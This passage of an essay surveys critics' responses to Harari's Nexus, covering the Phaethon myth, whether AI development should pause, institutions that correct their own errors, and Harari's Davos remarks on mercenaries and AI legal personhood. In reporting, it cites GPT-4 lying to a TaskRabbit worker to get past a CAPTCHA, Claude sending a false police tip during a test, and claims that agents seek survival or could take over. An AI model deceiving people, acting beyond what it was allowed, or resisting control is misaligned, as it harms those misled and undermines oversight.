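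Another question is who should hold such a power. Karpf, writing about the September essay, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American, did not believe that an Anthropic proposal for global coordination was a genuine call to slow down. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

Anthropic acknowledged in that proposal that a pause would hold only if the leading AI companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Jupiter could see the chariot, whereas inspectors would have to find out what companies in several countries were training inside their data centres.

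## What critics have answered

Reviewers of *Nexus* have said very little about Phaethon. Most discuss the sorcerer's apprentice or the book's general alarm about AI, and no classicist seems to have published a reply to Harari's version of the myth. One exception is a blogger who, in *Don't Read This Book* (2024), judged *Nexus* by the extract in *The Guardian* and complained of "barely-researched references" to both fables. The complaint has some merit, since Harari drops or changes some details. But the blogger objects mainly to Harari's view of AI, and correcting the myths wouldn't answer that objection.

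The Daily Economy's review, *Icarus to AI*, brings in the story of Icarus and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the *Metamorphoses*, Icarus flies too close to the sun on wings his father made from feathers and wax, and falls into the sea. The reviewer admits that Icarus isn't in *Nexus*, but doesn't mention that Phaethon is. Icarus would suit Harari's purpose less well, because the wings do nothing on their own and the boy hurts only himself. *Frankenstein* has a creation with aims of its own, which both of Harari's fables lack.

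### Whether anyone could follow the maxim

The maxim is hard to follow because people often find out whether they can control a power only by trying it. Doing nothing can also lead to deaths. Harari presents this side in his prologue. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that AI may save the world and that developing it is a moral obligation, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wants to use it against disease, poverty and environmental damage. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of the same year, Andreessen went further and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

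Both men disagree with Harari about whether people can control AI, but neither really disputes the maxim. Andreessen describes AI as something people own, use and control, and if he is right, the maxim doesn't apply to it. Kurzweil takes the dangers more seriously but expects people to manage them. The number of lives AI might save doesn't show that people can control it.

The number does matter to anyone deciding whether to wait. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even on the very generous assumption that AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more people than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, counting only people alive today.

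The blogger scoffs at Harari for taking seriously a survey in which more than a third of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Guesses about an unprecedented event deserve some suspicion, but even if 10 percent is ten times too high, 1 percent is still above the threshold, provided a delay could remove most of that risk. Nobody knows whether it could, which is the weakest part of the case for waiting.

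The maxim remains a poor rule for people who can't tell in advance what they can control. Harari's practical proposals are more useful here because they are about finding and correcting mistakes.

### Fear of the unknown

The Daily Economy also objects that Harari treats AI as one definable thing, when the term covers a set of inventions that are "more incremental than they are revolutionary". On this view, he is using an old fear of the unknown to scare people about ChatGPT.

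Splice Today's *Yuval Noah Harari Cries Wolf In His New Book On AI* (2024) predicts that Harari's doomsday scenarios will never happen and describes more mundane faults in AI. The reviewer says that a chatbot asked to draw your sister riding a horse will produce a six-legged centaur, because the software doesn't treat objects as separate. The reviewer is more worried about the bad information people get from such systems, which also side with users who are hateful or delusional.

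The centaur image has dated quickly, since by late 2026 AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to call incremental. But this progress is evidence of how fast AI is improving and offers little evidence about whether people can control it. A very capable system might be easy to stop, and something with no intelligence can be hard to stop, like Goethe's broom, which floods a house. The chatbot described in Splice Today, which never refuses a task unless someone has programmed it to, is closer to the broom than most of Harari's scenarios are.

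Harari also relies on events that had already happened when he wrote, not only on the unknown. One of his examples is a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had to get past a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. As Philosophy Now retells it, GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle and went to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people, to find someone who could. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a visual impairment. The deception was small and served a goal that people had set.

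Despite mocking Icarus and Frankenstein, The Daily Economy's reviewer concedes that Harari's position is "hardly out on the fringe" and that people have come to treat the spread of AI as inevitable. The reviewer also says that a pause for reflection would be useful.

### Whether Harari underrates people

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, accuses Harari of stacking the deck "in favor of AI and against human agency." The reviewer thinks he makes AI nearly godlike and people nearly helpless. The best example is QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. Harari points to its far-reaching consequences and, by the reviewer's account, then supposes that AI could create ideologies almost everyone would find compelling. But QAnon convinced only some of the Americans who were already inclined to believe wild conspiracy theories.

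That correction is fair, though Harari does have some evidence. According to Philosophy Now, he cites a study in which people were good at spotting disinformation written by humans but fell for disinformation written by AI. Being fooled by a false statement is still far from adopting a new creed, but an ideology can do a great deal of damage without convincing most people.

Reason's reviewer also complains that nobody in Harari's scenarios takes countermeasures. Harari discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips exterminates humanity. The reviewer replies that no one releases an untested product with a single goal, and that self-driving cars don't shoot off in a straight line at top speed. That reply is reassuring about faults that testers can see, but less so after the o3 experiment, and Claude sent its false police tip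 during a test.

The neuroscientist Irene Tracey put a gentler version of the objection to Harari when he spoke at Davos in January 2026. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), she argues that people would care more about Usain Bolt than about a robot that outran him, and may go on valuing human authors in the same way. Harari asks her whether she would follow a human financial consultant with a life story or an AI that has none but gives better advice.

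This is a much better argument than the one about QAnon, because it doesn't require anyone to be gullible. Sensible people could hand AI one decision after another, each for a good reason, until it has built a financial system that no human understands. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a report on the same session, adds that Harari compared people in that position to horses, which cannot understand the human systems around them.

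But Reason's charge of exaggeration fits other parts of the talk. Harari told the audience that the last four years had demonstrated that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". The incidents Anthropic disclosed don't support a claim that strong.

### Answering myths with a myth

Some reviewers have applied Harari's view of shared fictions to *Nexus* itself. The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari’s latest book constructs entire dystopian futures* observes that anyone can tell a story in more than one way, and gives Myanmar as an example. Harari treats the massacres of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority there, as a turning point in history because Facebook's algorithms spread misinformation about them. The reviewer says that experts generally give Facebook a smaller role than Harari does, and that Harari builds whole dystopias on his account of the massacres.

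Historian Niall Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, suspects that doom sells Harari's books. He points out that *Sapiens* warned about global warming and pollution, and that its successor, *Homo Deus*, described people dissolving in a torrent of data. The NZ Herald places *Nexus* in a genre that economist Michael Muthukrishna calls "The One Thing That Explains Everything", and counts it among the worst of the many books on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

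Ferguson's point about the market is a reason to read Harari carefully, but it doesn't make Harari wrong. Andreessen, who invests in technology companies, has a commercial interest in optimism too. Global warming is also still dangerous, even though Harari has moved on to computers.

Harari has a better defence in his own view of fictions. He holds that all political systems rest on them, but that a society can change its order more easily if it is honest about where that order came from. By this standard, a writer may tell stories about the future as long as he labels them as stories, and Harari does. Reason quotes him calling some of his scenarios "wild speculations", though it takes this as an admission of weakness.

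Readers repeat the scenario without the label, much as they repeated the maxim without Harari's criticism of the fables. A forecast that can turn out false is more useful than a scenario that might happen. Harari's ten-year warning of August 2026 comes closer to such a forecast, though the words "on current trends" would let him say that the trends had changed if it proved wrong.

### Who "we" are

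*Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (2024), an essay in *The Atlantic* by the historian Daniel Immerwahr, has a heading that calls Harari's warning alarming and raises the question of whether it helps people avoid the danger. It might not, partly because a sentence about powers that "we" summon doesn't identify who should act differently.

Other reviewers name the people they hold responsible. The Spectator says Facebook's choices not to change its recommendation system or hire enough moderators in places like Myanmar "are human decisions". Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) brings up Robodebt, a scandal in which the Australian government used flawed algorithms to look for welfare cheats. The reviewer blames politicians as well as programmers for trying to hand over compassion and due diligence to a machine.

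People who write about climate change have had the same argument over the word "Anthropocene", a name for the period when human activity has profoundly altered the earth. The Swedish human ecologist Andreas Malm (2015), in *The Anthropocene Myth*, objects that humanity as a whole never chose to burn coal on a large scale. The steam engines were installed by factory owners in early nineteenth-century Britain, who were a tiny minority even there. People in northern India already knew how to burn coal but had little interest in it, and the British had to force farmers into the mines. By Malm's figures, the 19 million people of New York State used more energy than 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa.

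Malm argues that human beings have been able to make fire for a very long time, so this ability can't explain why a fossil economy appeared only two centuries ago. He adds that blaming everyone amounts to blaming no one. Malm and Hornborg had already argued in *The geology of mankind* (2014) that talking about humanity as a species is bad analysis and discourages action.

This counts heavily against the belief that a flaw in human nature makes people reach for dangerous powers. Harari rejects that belief too, and writes near the end of *Nexus* that "the fault isn't with our nature but with our information networks." Malm could still ask the same question, though, because every large society has information networks and not all of them go wrong in the same way. Harari answers that some networks are much better than others at correcting their mistakes. That may explain why one country does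 better than another, but it explains little about who makes the decisions inside it.

The Soviet Union is a problem for Malm's own argument, because it had no capitalists and burned fossil fuels at least as dirtily. He sets this aside on the grounds that the Soviet system no longer exists. But the Soviet case is still some evidence for Harari's view that how a system handles information and error matters as well as who is in charge.

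The case against saying "we" is stronger for AI than for the climate. Most people in rich countries burn fuel every day, but only a few companies and governments decide to train the most capable models. Harari has become more specific about this, describing AI systems at Davos as immigrants that would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States.

The myth is also specific about who decides, since one boy asks for the chariot and one father gives it to him. Sharrock takes Malm's objection seriously but keeps the word "Anthropocene" because people recognise it. Her article also mentions *Whoa!*, a modern version of the story by the poet John Shoptaw, who based his Phaethon partly on Donald Trump. Shoptaw began the poem after Trump announced in 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

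### Institutions instead of a sorcerer

As a remedy, Harari ends *Nexus* by asking people to give up "fantasies of infallibility" and take on the "rather mundane work" of building institutions with strong self-correcting mechanisms, or ways to find and fix their own errors. Scientists repeat each other's experiments and review each other's papers. Voters can remove a government if they can find out what it has done. A church that considers its holy book infallible has no comparable way to revise a harmful rule, and a dictatorship that puts order first is slow to admit mistakes.

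Harari wants institutions in which people and computers together check that new algorithms are safe and fair. He would ban bots that pretend to be human, and he calls for international treaties to restrict AI. The Daily Economy reports that he recognises such treaties would be hard to enforce.

Reason finds these proposals "strangely muted" after so much alarm. Walter Cummins, in the California Review of Books, calls the hope behind them a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and says fulfilling it would take a radical enlightenment unlike any in human history. He also wonders whether Harari can clear human nature of blame when people are so easily misled.

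Cummins asks for more than a self-correcting mechanism needs, since it is supposed to work with people as they are. Peer review doesn't depend on scientists being humble, because their rivals have good reason to look for mistakes. Cummins's own example illustrates this. He notes that scientists resist findings that upset established theories, but that new theories are usually accepted in the end.

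Reason makes a more serious objection to Harari's account of science. He stresses institutions that "reward skepticism and innovation rather than conformity", and the reviewer replies that a faculty of moral philosophers would qualify, yet it doesn't make objective progress as biologists do. Science corrects itself because an experiment can contradict what everyone involved believes. An institution for AI would therefore need tests that a model can fail and the authority to act when one does. Harari says little about how to design such tests, and Australian Book Review notes that he leaves out technical advances in understanding AI and new proposals for guardrails.

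Speed is another problem. Harari describes an Iranian surveillance system that recognises women without headscarves in private cars and texts them a threat within seconds, "with no time for any human to review and authorize the procedure." A court could overturn the penalty months later, but the threat would already have had its effect.

Harari does argue that democracies might cope better, because their information and decisions are spread among many people, which makes it harder for one AI to gain control of everything. A dictatorship would be easier to control, since an AI would only have to win over the person at the top. Splice Today makes fun of a scenario in *Nexus* in which an AI wakes a dictator in the middle of the night to recommend a murder. The scene is lurid, but it illustrates this weakness fairly well.

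### Convergence and mercenaries

In his 2026 review of *Nexus* for Philosophy Now, Frank Robinson suggests an outcome that he says Harari doesn't address. People already use technology to repair and replace parts of their bodies, and Robinson expects this to continue until the line between humans and machines blurs, leaving no conflict between the two. He writes of the people of the future that "They'll still be us," more mechanical but with minds like ours.

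In the myth's terms, Robinson would make Phaethon strong enough to drive. That would solve the problem if it happened in time, but AI models improve within months and Robinson's convergence has no timetable. It might also make things worse for people who couldn't afford the upgrade or didn't want it, because they would have to live with far more powerful neighbours as well as AI. A person with a machine in his head would also still need to be able to correct it and switch it off.

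Harari told a different story at Davos. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, was losing a war against the Picts and the Scots, so he invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight for him. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari said everyone understands this risk with human mercenaries, who have minds of their own, but world leaders who want AI to fight their wars don't see the same risk with AI.

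The story mixes legend with history, but it is a better warning about agents than either fable in *Nexus*. The mercenaries can make plans, and they stay after defeating the enemy. The story also fits the network problem, because the Britons' disunity helps the mercenaries win. But it depends on the assumption that AI would want a country of its own, which Harari's critics doubt.

When Tracey asked what boundaries he would like to see, Harari began by wondering whether words could still change the world. He had been more definite in his talk, where he asked leaders to decide now whether to recognise AI systems as legal persons. Digital Watch explains that this status could let them hold property, file lawsuits and run businesses. Harari said the decision was already ten years late for social media, and that in another ten years somebody else would have made it for the courts and the financial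 markets. Refusing recognition would keep AI from owning a company in its own name, but a company's human directors could still follow an AI's advice on every decision.
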